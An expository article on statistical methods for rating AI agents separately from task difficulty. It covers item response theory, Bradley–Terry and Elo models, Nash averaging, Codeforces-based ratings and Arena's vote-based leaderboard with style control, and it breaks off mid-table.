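# Separating agent skill from task difficulty when rating AI systems

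## Why a raw score mixes skill with difficulty, and how rating models separate them

An AI system's score on a test depends on how able the system is and how hard the test is. Rating models are statistical methods that estimate the two separately. Educational testers developed some of them to compare pupils who had taken different exams. Mathematicians and chess players developed similar ones to rank competitors who had not all played each other. AI evaluators now use both kinds because new systems keep being released, old tests become too easy, and two systems released a year apart may have few tests in common.

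A rating applies to an agent, which is a model together with its settings and scaffold. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The simplest summary of an agent's results is the raw average, the mean of its scores over a set of tasks or benchmarks. This average rests on an assumption about how much each item should count. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) describes the sum score as a measurement model in its own right, one in which every item counts equally.

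Suppose each agent has an ability θ and each test has a difficulty b on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap θ − b, by a formula given below. Agent A, with θ = 0, takes an easy test with b = −1 and scores 73%. Agent B is more capable, with θ = 1, but takes a hard test with b = 2 and scores 27%. Ranking them by score would wrongly put A above B.

Raw scores also distort trends. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year, from −2 to 4, and each year's agent takes the same test, with difficulty b = 0.

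| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability θ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Gain in points | | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

Progress is steady, but the scores make it appear to speed up and then stall. By the last two years the test is close to saturation, meaning that the best agents score so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. If the test measured a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, an observer could conclude that the danger had levelled off when it was still growing just as fast.

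Educational testers also faced this problem. Lord (1951), in *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured*, started from the observation that peculiarities of a test's items can sharply change how a group's scores are distributed. Frederic Lord's work at the Educational Testing Service led to item response theory (IRT), a family of models that predict each result from the examinee's ability and the item's difficulty.

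### The Rasch, two-parameter, Bradley–Terry and Elo formulas

The simplest member of the IRT family, and the source of the numbers above, is the model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. On every task, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, about 2.7.

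Rasch's formula gives all tasks the same steepness. Real tasks differ. On some, a small gain in ability turns likely failure into likely success; on others the chance creeps up slowly. The statistician Allan Birnbaum therefore gave each task its own slope a, which psychometricians call discrimination, in *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968):

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The two-parameter model gives each task a slope as well as a difficulty, and it reduces to Rasch's model when all the slopes are equal. An agent one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 62% of the time if the slope is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2. Birnbaum had evidence that the slope parameter was needed. In five language tests taken by 3,805 people, the correlation between single items and the total score varied at least five times as much as sampling error could explain. Another variant, for multiple-choice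 questions, adds a floor to the success rate, since an agent that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time.

Rating competitors against each other is an older problem. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked on it for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the same model in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength π, and

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

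If λ is the logarithm of π, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−(λᵢ − λⱼ))), which is Rasch's formula with an opponent in place of the task.

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, made a similar idea practical for chess federations. With ratings R, the expected score of player i against player j is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

and after each game the player's new rating is R + K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one unit on the Rasch scale equals about 174 Elo points. A player rated 1500 who faces one rated 1700 has an expected score of 0.24. With K = 32, a win brings 24 points and a loss costs 8. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, describe Elo as essentially Bradley–Terry with updates after every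 contest. The updating suits people, whose play improves and declines. For an agent that never changes it has a drawback, because the final rating depends on the order of the contests; a single Bradley–Terry fit to all the results at once does not.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows in two ways that the likeness between tasks and opponents is exact. First, a task of difficulty b can be treated as a player of strength b, which the agent beats by solving the task and loses to by failing. Second, suppose two agents attempt the same task and exactly one succeeds. The probability that it is agent i is exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)), which does not depend on the task's difficulty. For agents A and B above, B is the one that succeeds in 73% of such cases, whether the task is trivial or nearly impossible. Rasch thought a comparison of two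 people should not depend on which questions they happened to get. He called this property specific objectivity and regarded it as the mark of real measurement.

### Fitting ability and difficulty together

Evaluators can't observe ability θ or difficulty b directly, so they estimate both from a response table with one row per agent and one column per task. Each cell holds a 1 for a success, a 0 for a failure, or a blank if the agent never attempted the task. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable.

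In practice a computer can start with every number at zero and improve them by rounds. Say an agent solved 60 tasks where the current numbers predict 52. The program raises that agent's ability. If more agents solved a task than the numbers predict, the program lowers the task's difficulty. Each change alters the other predictions, so the rounds continue until the numbers settle. When they do, each agent's predicted total of successes matches its actual total, and the same holds for each task. (In the two-parameter model the totals that match for agents are weighted by slope.)

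When there are few tasks, this simple procedure gives biased difficulty estimates no matter how many agents are added, because each new agent adds another unknown ability. Truong and Koyejo judge the bias small for AI benchmarks with more than a hundred questions. For shorter tests, statisticians either average over an assumed distribution of abilities or, in the Rasch model only, use a version of the likelihood from which the abilities cancel. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a distribution of plausible values for every ability and difficulty, and update it with the results. They give a range of values for each ability and difficulty instead of a single best guess.

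A rating model can compare A, which took only the easy test, with B, which took only the hard one, through a third agent that took both. Suppose this agent, C, scores 82% on the easy test and 18% on the hard one. On the log-odds scale those scores are +1.5 and −1.5, so the hard test is 3 units harder. A's 73% on the easy test is +1.0, half a unit below C, and B's 27% on the hard test is −1.0, half a unit above C. B is therefore one unit more skilled than A.

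Psychometricians call this linking. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists the designs that testing programmes use for it, which rest on shared people, shared items or random assignment of people to test forms. The shared-people design is unusually easy to use with agents, because a model does not get tired or learn from the first test as a pupil does. An evaluator can run an old model on a new test years later, provided the developer still offers the model and the scaffold has not changed.

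### When the ranking differs from the raw average

If every agent attempts every task equally often, the Rasch model ranks the agents in the same order as their raw totals. An agent's fitted ability is the value of θ at which its predicted total equals its actual total. The predicted total is the sum of 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))) over the tasks. This sum increases with θ and is the same function for every agent, since all agents face the same tasks, so a higher total always gives a higher θ. Which tasks an agent solved doesn't matter, because under this model the total contains all the information about ability in the agent's answers. Hamilton and colleagues note that, similarly, Bradley–Terry ratings and win counts give the same ranking in a tournament where everyone plays everyone.

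In the Open LLM Leaderboard data in Truong and Koyejo's book, for example, 4,416 models each answered the same 21,176 questions, so a Rasch fit would rank them exactly as their accuracy does. The fit would add an estimate of how far apart the models are in skill. In the table of steady progress above, the step from 95% to 98% is as long as the step from 50% to 73%.

When agents attempt different tasks, ranking them by skill can give a different order from ranking them by raw score. The score expected at a given skill level depends on which tasks an agent attempted, so an agent that scores 27% can be rated above one that scores 73%. One collection of results from HELM, a Stanford suite of language-model benchmarks, covers 172 models and 217,268 questions, with unattempted questions treated as missing values. Rating models were built for such tables, and they have their clearest advantage over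 averages here because they correct for the difficulty of the tasks each agent attempted. However, they don't correct for selective reporting. If a developer runs ten tests and publishes only the six that went well, whether a result is missing depends on how well the agent did, and a standard fit will rate the agent too high.

Unequal slopes change the ranking even in a complete table. The two-parameter model ranks by a weighted total, in which each solved task counts in proportion to its slope. Birnbaum illustrated this with four items whose slopes are 100, 100, 1 and 1. An examinee who solves only one steep item scores 100 and outranks someone who solves both shallow ones and scores 2. He made the example extreme on purpose and expected typical tests to have far milder weights.

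Difficulty does not affect the weights. If two agents attempt the same two equally steep tasks and each solves a different one, they get the same rating, because the extra credit for solving the harder task is offset by the extra penalty for failing the easier one.

Psychometricians have argued for decades about whether to allow unequal slopes. Rasch's followers hold that tasks with odd slopes measure something else and that test makers should remove them. Their opponents reply that a model should describe the data, and that removing tasks discards information. Moses points out a drawback to each approach. Removing ill-fitting tasks can narrow the skill the test was meant to cover, while weighting by slope makes some tasks count for more than their authors intended, which is hard to explain to test takers. The second drawback is especially relevant to AI agents, because an evaluator may think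 a rare, difficult step in a cyberattack is the one that matters, and a fitted slope may give it almost no weight. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, allows unequal slopes, while other ratings of agents use the Rasch form.

### What the results cannot determine

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every predicted probability the same, so the zero point is a convention, such as "the average agent has ability 0". The unit is also a convention, since doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving the slopes doesn't change the probabilities either. It is therefore meaningless to call one agent "twice as able" as another on such a scale. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) proposes to fix this by defining zero as mastery of none of a fixed domain of tasks and the top of the scale as mastery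 of all of it. That may work for a school syllabus, but a scale with a fixed top would bring back saturation for agents that keep outgrowing their tests.

Missing links between agents and tasks are a harder limit. Without agent C, one could raise B's skill and the hard test's difficulty by the same amount without changing any prediction. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) states that in Bradley–Terry models, if two groups have no comparisons between them, no amount of data will make it possible to rank members of one against members of the other. The same rule applies to a table of agents and tasks. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) represents such a table as a network, with a line from each agent to each task it attempted. If the network splits into separate pieces, ratings in one piece can't be compared with ratings in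 another.

Finite ratings require more than a connected network. Under maximum likelihood, a task that all agents solve has no finite difficulty, because the predicted number of successes approaches the number of agents only as b goes to minus infinity. The difficulty of a task that no agent solves goes to plus infinity, as does the ability of an agent that solves every task. The general condition, which Hamilton and colleagues take from a 1957 paper by L. R. Ford, is that for every division of the competitors into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. This condition fails if a new generation of agents solves every task that older agents ever attempted, and evaluators then move to harder tasks that the older agents never try. The estimated distance between the generations is then infinite, even though the table is connected.

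A Bayesian prior makes all these estimates finite, but Moses notes that it also pulls them toward the middle of the prior, so people below the average are rated too high and people above it too low. In AI evaluation, the agents far above the average are usually the newest and most capable ones, whose dangerous skills evaluators most want to measure. When few tasks are informative at that level, a prior can make these agents look closer to the rest than they are.

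The last limit matters most for trends. If you stretch the ability scale at some points, squeeze it at others, and bend the assumed curve to match, each agent keeps the same chance of success on each task, so the model fits exactly as well as before. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009), an economist's critique of using test scores to judge schools and teachers, quotes psychometricians who concluded that a good fit alone supports no more than an ordering.

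Zermelo's formula provides an example. In the table above, ability θ rises from −2 to 4 in equal steps. Measured as a strength π, the exponential of θ, the same agents go from 0.14 through 0.37, 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20 to 55, with each step larger than the last. No test result could support one description over the other.

Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, found in six sets of real test data that harder items tended to have steeper slopes, and showed that a suitable transformation of the ability scale removes the pattern. Ballou reproduces one of Lord's transformations, a cubic formula, and reports that Lord saw no firm reason to prefer the original scale to the new one. The formula turns the equal steps between abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into steps of about 1.4, 2.0 and 2.8. If a series of agents gained one unit on the original scale in each of two years,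 their progress would appear 44% faster in the second year on the new scale.

Defenders of the Rasch scale reply that equal steps on it have a definite meaning if the results meet certain strict conditions, one of which is that a task harder for one agent is harder for all. A scale then exists on which success depends only on ability minus difficulty, and the only changes that preserve this simple difference are a new zero and a new unit. Ballou accepts the mathematics but doubts its use, because the conditions are hard to verify and the scale that makes the formula simple may not be the one on which anyone cares about progress. That objection seems right, but it doesn't rule out factual claims about odds, such as that the odds of success on every task in a set rose 2.7-fold in a year. Saying that skill grew by the same amount as last year adds a convention to such a claim, namely that equal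 multiples of the odds count as equal gains in skill.

Sudden changes in the pace of progress are also more robust to stretching the scale than gradual ones. If the pace doubles on a particular date, it will still be twice as fast just after that date as just before it under any smooth stretching of the scale. Over windows of a year or two on either side, the stretching does affect the comparison. Another option is to use an external measure of ability. The evaluation organisation METR uses a time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks at which an agent succeeds half the time. This unit has a real-world meaning, but it leaves open whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for machines.

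### How to judge a rating

A good fit is weak evidence that a rating of AI agents can be trusted, so evaluators need other checks, such as whether the rating is stable. Under Rasch's model, any subset of calibrated questions should give the same estimate of a person's ability, within sampling error. An evaluator can test this by dropping a third of the tasks or swapping in new ones, refitting the model, and checking whether the agents' ranking and the slope of the trend stay the same.

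Prediction is a stricter test because a forecast can be clearly wrong. Researchers can hide some of the results, fit the model to the rest, and compare its forecasts with the hidden results. A fair baseline is a simple one, such as each agent's average adjusted for how other agents did on the hidden task. The rating model's extra parameters are useful only if it predicts better than this baseline.

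The stated uncertainty must also be accurate, especially near the top of a test. On 100 independent questions of equal difficulty, an agent that scores 50% has a standard error of 0.2 units of ability under the Rasch model. At 98%, the standard error is about 0.71, roughly three and a half times as large, even though the percentage itself looks more precise. Both figures understate the true uncertainty because they assume that the difficulties are known and the model is correct.

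For dangerous capabilities, the most important test of a rating method is whether it detects real changes in the pace of progress without raising false alarms. Evaluators can check this by simulating agents that improve at a constant rate, giving them the actual set of tests with its gaps, and counting how often the method reports an acceleration. They can then add an acceleration to the simulation and measure how often, and how late, the method detects it. A false alarm could lead to costly and unnecessary precautions, while evaluators who detect a change late could report a steady pace for months after it had changed.

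## Atari games and Codeforces problems rated as opponents

An evaluator can enter a task in an Elo system as an opponent with its own rating. If the tasks' ratings are unknown, each success raises the agent's rating and lowers the task's, and each failure does the reverse. If the tasks already have good ratings, the evaluator can keep those fixed and estimate only the agent's. Atari games have no difficulty ratings, so the evaluator has to estimate them from the agents' scores. Problems on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, already have ratings based on how human contestants did.

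### Cyclic strengths

Researchers use the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of more than fifty Atari 2600 games, to compare game-playing agents. An agent gets a score in each game instead of a pass or fail, and points in one game aren't comparable to points in another. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) studied the results of agents against tasks, as on Atari, and of agents against each other, as in Go. In both cases, a single rating per player, whether agent or task, explains the results only if each result depends on the difference between the two players' ratings.

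Among agents that play each other, Elo ratings cannot reproduce the win rates when strengths are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the ratings can match the win rates if and only if, for every trio of agents A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero.

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. The log-odds of each result are 2.2, so they sum to 6.6 around the cycle. All three agents win equally often overall, so Elo gives them the same rating and predicts 50% for every match, which is wrong by 40 percentage points each time. Now suppose we add an exact copy of C to the pool and refit the ratings.

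| Agent | Rating before | Rating after adding a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −72 |
| B | 0 | +72 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | | 0 |

A drops because it now faces its worst opponent twice, and B rises because it faces its favourite opponent twice. Nobody's play has changed, yet the ratings now give A a 30% chance against B, which it still beats nine times in ten. (The example comes from Balduzzi and colleagues, who put the shift at 63 points. Matching each agent's predicted wins to its actual wins gives 72.)

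Real programs can form cycles too. One version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat another version 70% of the time. The second version beat a rival program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

Multidimensional Elo, the remedy that Balduzzi and colleagues propose, gives each agent two extra numbers, u and v, besides its rating r:

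log-odds that i beats j = rᵢ − rⱼ + uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ

The extra numbers place each agent at a point on a plane. If A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1.59 and all have ratings of zero, the last two terms together equal 2.2 for each step of the cycle, and the model reproduces all three 90% win rates. It also predicted the correct favourite in all three Go pairings. However, an agent's strength is no longer one number, so there is no single quantity to plot as a trend.

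Tasks never play each other, so agents and tasks can't form this kind of cycle. The equivalent problem arises when one agent does well on exactly the tasks where another does badly, because no single difficulty for a task then holds for both agents.

### Copies of tasks, and Nash averaging

Duplicated tasks distort ratings much as duplicated agents do. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three agents take three tasks, and then an evaluator adds a minor variant of the third task.

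| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Average with the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 88 |

The variant reverses the order, although it tests nothing new. A rating model does not fix this. On a complete table of passes and fails, a Rasch fit ranks agents by their totals, so its ranking would reverse along with the ranking by average. A two-parameter fit could make the problem worse. Results on near-identical tasks tend to match, which leads the model to estimate steep slopes for those tasks and give them extra weight.

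Nash averaging replaces the plain average with a weighted one, using weights from an imaginary two-player game. One player chooses a mix of agents to maximize the score, while the other chooses a mix of tasks to minimize it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. An agent's rating is its average score on the equilibrium mix of tasks. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly.

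For the three original tasks above, the equilibrium puts 70% of the weight on task 1 and 30% on task 3. A and C tie at 85.1, just ahead of B at 85.0. An exact copy of task 3 would share its 30% and leave every rating unchanged. Similarly, in the cycle of three agents, a copy of C takes half of C's weight and all the agents remain tied. A drawback of the method is that task 2 has no influence on the ratings, even though A outscores C by 19 points on it.

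Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published scores on 54 Atari games. Their 20 entries included many deep reinforcement learning agents (neural networks that learn by trial and error), a human player and a program that acted at random. They rescaled the scores in each game to run from 0 to 1. The human ranked eighth by plain average, with 0.47 against 0.76 for the best agent, but tied for first with four agents under Nash averaging. Nash averaging gave all the weight to five games, including *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, on which the average entry scored less than 0.08. They concluded that the Atari collection leans towards games that agents are good at, and that agents had probably not yet surpassed people.

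The tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because every agent with a positive weight in such an equilibrium necessarily ties for first. The result does show that there was a mix of Atari games on which no agent in the pool outscored the human. The method doesn't let the evaluator decide whether that mix is a fair test of general skill.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found a more serious fault in Nash averaging. When they ran it on eight agents and 54 games, it gave weight to only four games. When they added a human and a random player, it again gave weight to four games, but only one was from the original four. So Nash averaging is sensitive to new agents, even though it is immune to copies. This makes it a poor way to track trends, because a newly released agent can change which tasks count, and so change the ratings of older agents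 that nobody has retested.

### Deviation ratings and voting

In Nash averaging, the opponent looks for tasks that agents fail, even if all of them fail equally. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the opponent's goal by having two players each choose an agent and a third choose a game. Each of the first two earns their agent's score minus the rival's, and the third earns the size of the gap. The third player earns nothing from a game that every agent fails or that all agents play equally well, so the weight moves to hard games that some agents can solve.

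The method uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, which means that all three choices come from one joint lottery and no player would gain on average by ignoring it and committing to a single choice. An agent's deviation rating is what a player would gain by committing to that agent, which is always zero or less. Many lotteries meet the condition, so the algorithm finds one that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible, fixes the ratings this determines, and repeats for the remaining agents. Marris and colleagues prove that the resulting ratings are unique and that copies don't affect them.

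Their Atari data also had 20 entries, including much stronger agents than those of 2018. The human came 18th by plain average, ahead of only an early agent called DQN and the random player, but seventh by deviation rating. Agent57, MuZero and a version of R2D2 tied for first by deviation rating. Each far outscored the other two on some game, such as *Pitfall* for Agent57 and *Asteroids* for MuZero. The human's drop from joint first in 2018 to seventh reflects both the stronger pool and the new method, and the published results don't separate their effects.

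Neither method produces a number that can track progress over the years. Deviation ratings can't rise above zero, and both methods compare an agent only with the others in the pool. They help identify the best current agents, but they don't measure how much better those agents are than last year's.

Voting methods avoid the problem of incomparable scores by using only the order in which agents finish. Lanctot and colleagues treated each Atari game as a ballot ranking eight agents, and counted the ballots under nine voting rules. All nine rules put Rainbow first, even though no two of the 54 games ranked the agents in the same order. They favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which can detect cycles and, unlike Elo, resists distortion from copies of an agent. In their example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, but with ten copies of B in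 the pool, A's Elo-predicted chance of beating C is only 63%. However, voting ignores margins, so a narrow lead counts as much as a huge one, and a ranking alone can't show whether progress is speeding up.

These objections to Elo are mostly theoretical, and it has done well in practice. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods by how quickly they approached a correct ranking as results came in. In each round, a method selected a task and two agents, often at random, and updated its ranking using their scores. On Atari data with eight agents, the average error over 10,000 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.011 for Elo, 0.106 for an online form of Nash averaging and 0.260 for plain averaging. A newer method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, did best with 0.008. Its lead should be discounted somewhat, because the "correct" Atari ranking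 was the one that disagreed least with the rankings in the individual games, and the method minimises a smoothed version of that disagreement. Plain averaging was the worst method on Atari but among the best on simulated data, so its success on one set of tasks is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

### Codeforces problems with human ratings

Unlike Atari games, Codeforces problems have difficulty ratings that don't depend on the agents under test. The site derives these ratings from contest results. A problem is rated 2400 if contestants rated 2400 have a 50% chance of solving it when they first see it. An agent rated 2000 is 400 points lower, which means the odds are ten to one against it, a predicted chance of about 9%.

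An evaluator can run this backwards to rate a new agent. An agent that solves one in eleven of a large set of problems rated 2400 has a rating of 2000. One that solves half of them is rated 2400, and one that solves ten in eleven is rated 2800. Adding copies or new releases to the pool can't change an agent's rating, because the rating doesn't depend on other agents. However, it is accurate only if the human ratings of the problems are the right difficulties for an AI agent.

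Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, rated 33 models on 387 problems from 54 contests held between May and November 2024. A bot submitted the models' programs to Codeforces itself, so the site's hidden tests judged them, and each model had up to eight attempts per problem. To get a rating, the researchers placed the model in the human standings of each contest. If it came in at place m among n people with ratings rᵢ, its rating r for that contest was the solution of

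m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

The right-hand side is the number of people expected to beat a contestant rated r. A model's final rating was its average over 54 contests. OpenAI's o1-mini came first with 1578, ahead of 89% of human participants, followed by Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview with 1261. No other model reached 720. Most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points from one contest to the next, so a rating from a single contest was unreliable. Averaging reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points.

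Codeforces sorts its contests into divisions by difficulty, which provides a way to check these ratings. A good rating should be about the same whichever problems an agent faces.

| | Div. 1+2 (hardest) | Div. 2 | Div. 3 | Div. 4 (easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average problem rating | 2106 | 1779 | 1436 | 1276 |
| o1-mini's rating | 1197 | 1541 | 1906 | 1792 |
| GPT-4o's rating | 586 | 507 | 1111 | 1149 |

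The ratings fail this check badly, since o1-mini's results in Div. 1+2 and Div. 3 differ by 700 points, far more than chance would normally produce. One likely cause is that Quan and colleagues assumed models submit within the first minute. In easy contests, many people solve the same problems, so ranking depends heavily on time. An evaluator who moved from hard contests to easy ones between two releases would see a large jump in rating even if ability had not changed.

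For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested models on 584 problems from Codeforces and two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). They collected problems as the contests took place, before solutions could appear online. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, was rated 2116, within the top 1.5% of human contestants. It solved 83% of easy problems (rated up to 2000) and 53% of medium ones (up to 3000), but neither it nor any other model solved a hard problem.

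The zero is what the rating predicts, although the researchers took it as a sign of how far AI remained from the best humans. At a rating of 2116, the chance of solving a problem rated 3000 is 0.6%, and it is lower for anything harder. A person with the same rating would probably have solved none of these problems either. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), which appeared in the same month, reported much more favorable results, with o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching medal thresholds from past IOI and ICPC finals. The two findings are compatible because a contestant can win a medal without solving the hardest problem.

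The test settings affected the rating as much as the model did. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts per problem, about 600 points above the rating Zheng and colleagues measured. They found that allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the model's rating from 1793 to 2334 at its medium reasoning setting, and they suspected that tools explained most of the remaining gap. A trend line that mixed the two kinds of result could rise several hundred points even if no new model had been released. Current agents are far better programmers, but their ratings still depend on such choices.

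### Whether problems that are hard for people are hard for AI

In both studies, no model did better on a harder tier of problems than on an easier one, as the ratings predict. The finer predictions were much less accurate. Given its rating of 1578, o1-mini should have solved at least 83% of problems rated between 1000 and 1300, but only 43% of its attempts succeeded. Part of the gap is because the rating gave credit for later attempts. By contrast, o4-mini-high did better than predicted. The formula gives it a 10% chance of solving a problem rated 2500, the middle of the medium tier, but it solved 53% of the tier.

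The topic of a problem explains some of these errors, but its effect is clear only after correcting for difficulty. Quan and colleagues compared raw pass rates and concluded that models were weak at dynamic programming, a technique that builds a solution from the answers to smaller overlapping problems. o1-mini solved 11% of these problems, against 31% in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues gave each model a separate rating for each topic, which accounts for the difficulty of the problems, and found that dynamic programming was one of the models' strengths. In their collection, dynamic programming problems had an average rating of 2431, while the largest group of mathematics problems averaged 1608. An agent equally good at both topics would be expected to have a lower pass rate on the harder dynamic programming problems, so its raw average could wrongly suggest a weakness. The two studies tested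 different models, however, so real improvement may account for part of the reversal.

Each model's corrected rating also varied widely by topic. On combinatorics and dynamic programming, o4-mini-high rated above grandmaster level, which starts at 2400. On interactive problems, where the program exchanges messages with the judge, its rating fell to about 1500. Its chance of solving a problem with a human rating of 2000 could therefore be above 90% or about 5%, depending on the topic. Human contestants were more consistent across topics. Most models also did badly on problems that depend on one unexpected insight and well on those that call for standard techniques, perhaps because the training data contains so many worked examples of these techniques.

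Training can change this profile. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was nearly 1400 points better at combinatorics than V3, its counterpart without such reasoning, but it gained little on game theory. The measured improvement from V3 to R1 therefore depends heavily on which topics a contest includes. Uneven skills could also distort forecasts of dangerous abilities. An agent may find a step of a cyberattack routine even though human experts rate it very hard, and a forecast based on their ratings would then come too late.

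### An agent that solves everything

Suppose an agent attempts 20 problems rated 2400 and solves them all. If its true rating were 2800, the probability of a perfect score would be 15%. At 3200 it would be 82%, and at 3600 it would be 98%. Because this probability keeps rising with the rating, the best-fitting rating is infinite. The results support a lower limit of about 2720, below which the chance of a perfect score is less than one in twenty, but they don't support an upper limit.

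The formula in *CodeElo* gives a finite rating even to an agent that wins a contest (m = 1). First place gives a rating of about 2700 against 1,000 people all rated 1500, and about 3100 against 10,000 of them. The rating of an agent that always wins therefore depends on how many people took part and how good they were, and the agent's real ability could be far higher.

Setting harder problems is a partial remedy, because human results can rate problems only up to a certain difficulty. According to Zheng and colleagues, more than 99.9% of contestants cannot solve problems rated above 3000, so ratings at that level rest on very few successes. A problem that no contestant solves has no finite rating. The difficulty of problems beyond the best human programmers can be estimated only from the agents' own results, so the ratings again depend on which agents are in the pool.

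## Arena's Bradley–Terry ratings from people's votes

To rate an agent on Codeforces, an evaluator must know how hard each problem is. Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, avoids this by giving the same prompt to two models and asking a person which answer is better. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and then Arena, and is now a company that sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. In October 2026 it raised money at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

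A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both as bad, and learns the models' names only after voting. Arena first used Elo ratings but now fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together, with one coefficient θ for each AI model. A tie counts as half a win for each model, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The published scores use the same 400-point scale as chess ratings, and Arena set the scale's position by fixing the score of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1,114.

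In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking with 1507 ± 5 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). All of the top ten models scored above 1492. A 15-point lead gives a model an expected score of 52% against the lower-rated one, so the first and tenth models were nearly level.

### Why the leaderboard has no difficulty term

The voter in effect compares θ_A − b with θ_B − b, where θ_A and θ_B are the two models' skills and b is the prompt's difficulty. The difficulty cancels, as it does when exactly one of two agents solves a task. Arena therefore estimates one number for each model and none for the prompts, and it can use prompts that only two models ever attempt.

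Only difficulty that both models share cancels out. A prompt that is hard for A but not for B affects the vote, so the ratings still depend on the mix of prompts.

Task difficulty also affects the ratings through ties. Very easy prompts tend to produce ties, and very hard ones produce votes that both answers are bad, which Arena labels as another kind of tie. Suppose A wins 64% of the votes against B that aren't ties, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that about 36% of votes between May 2023 and August 2024 were ties of either kind. At that rate, counting each tie as half a win, A's overall score is 59% and its fitted lead is only 63 points. If ties rose to 50%, the lead would shrink to 49 points, even if A still won 64% of the other votes.

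A vote also records which answer a person preferred, not whether the answer was correct, so one model can win even when both write programs that don't work. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest because it sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It complained that voters rewarded impressive-looking answers over correct ones.

### Controlling for length and formatting

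LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that then ran the site, introduced a way to separate style from substance. "Style control" adds four terms to the regression:

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The z terms compare the two answers' length and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each term starts as the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, so a gap of 20 tokens gives a larger value between answers of 40 and 20 tokens than between answers of 520 and 500. The regression estimates the weights γ together with the abilities.

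Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with at most 0.031 for any kind of formatting. An increase of one unit on the rescaled length measure would raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%, equivalent to about 43 rating points. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

The correction moved some models a long way:

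| Model | Overall rank | With style control | Rank on hard prompts | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
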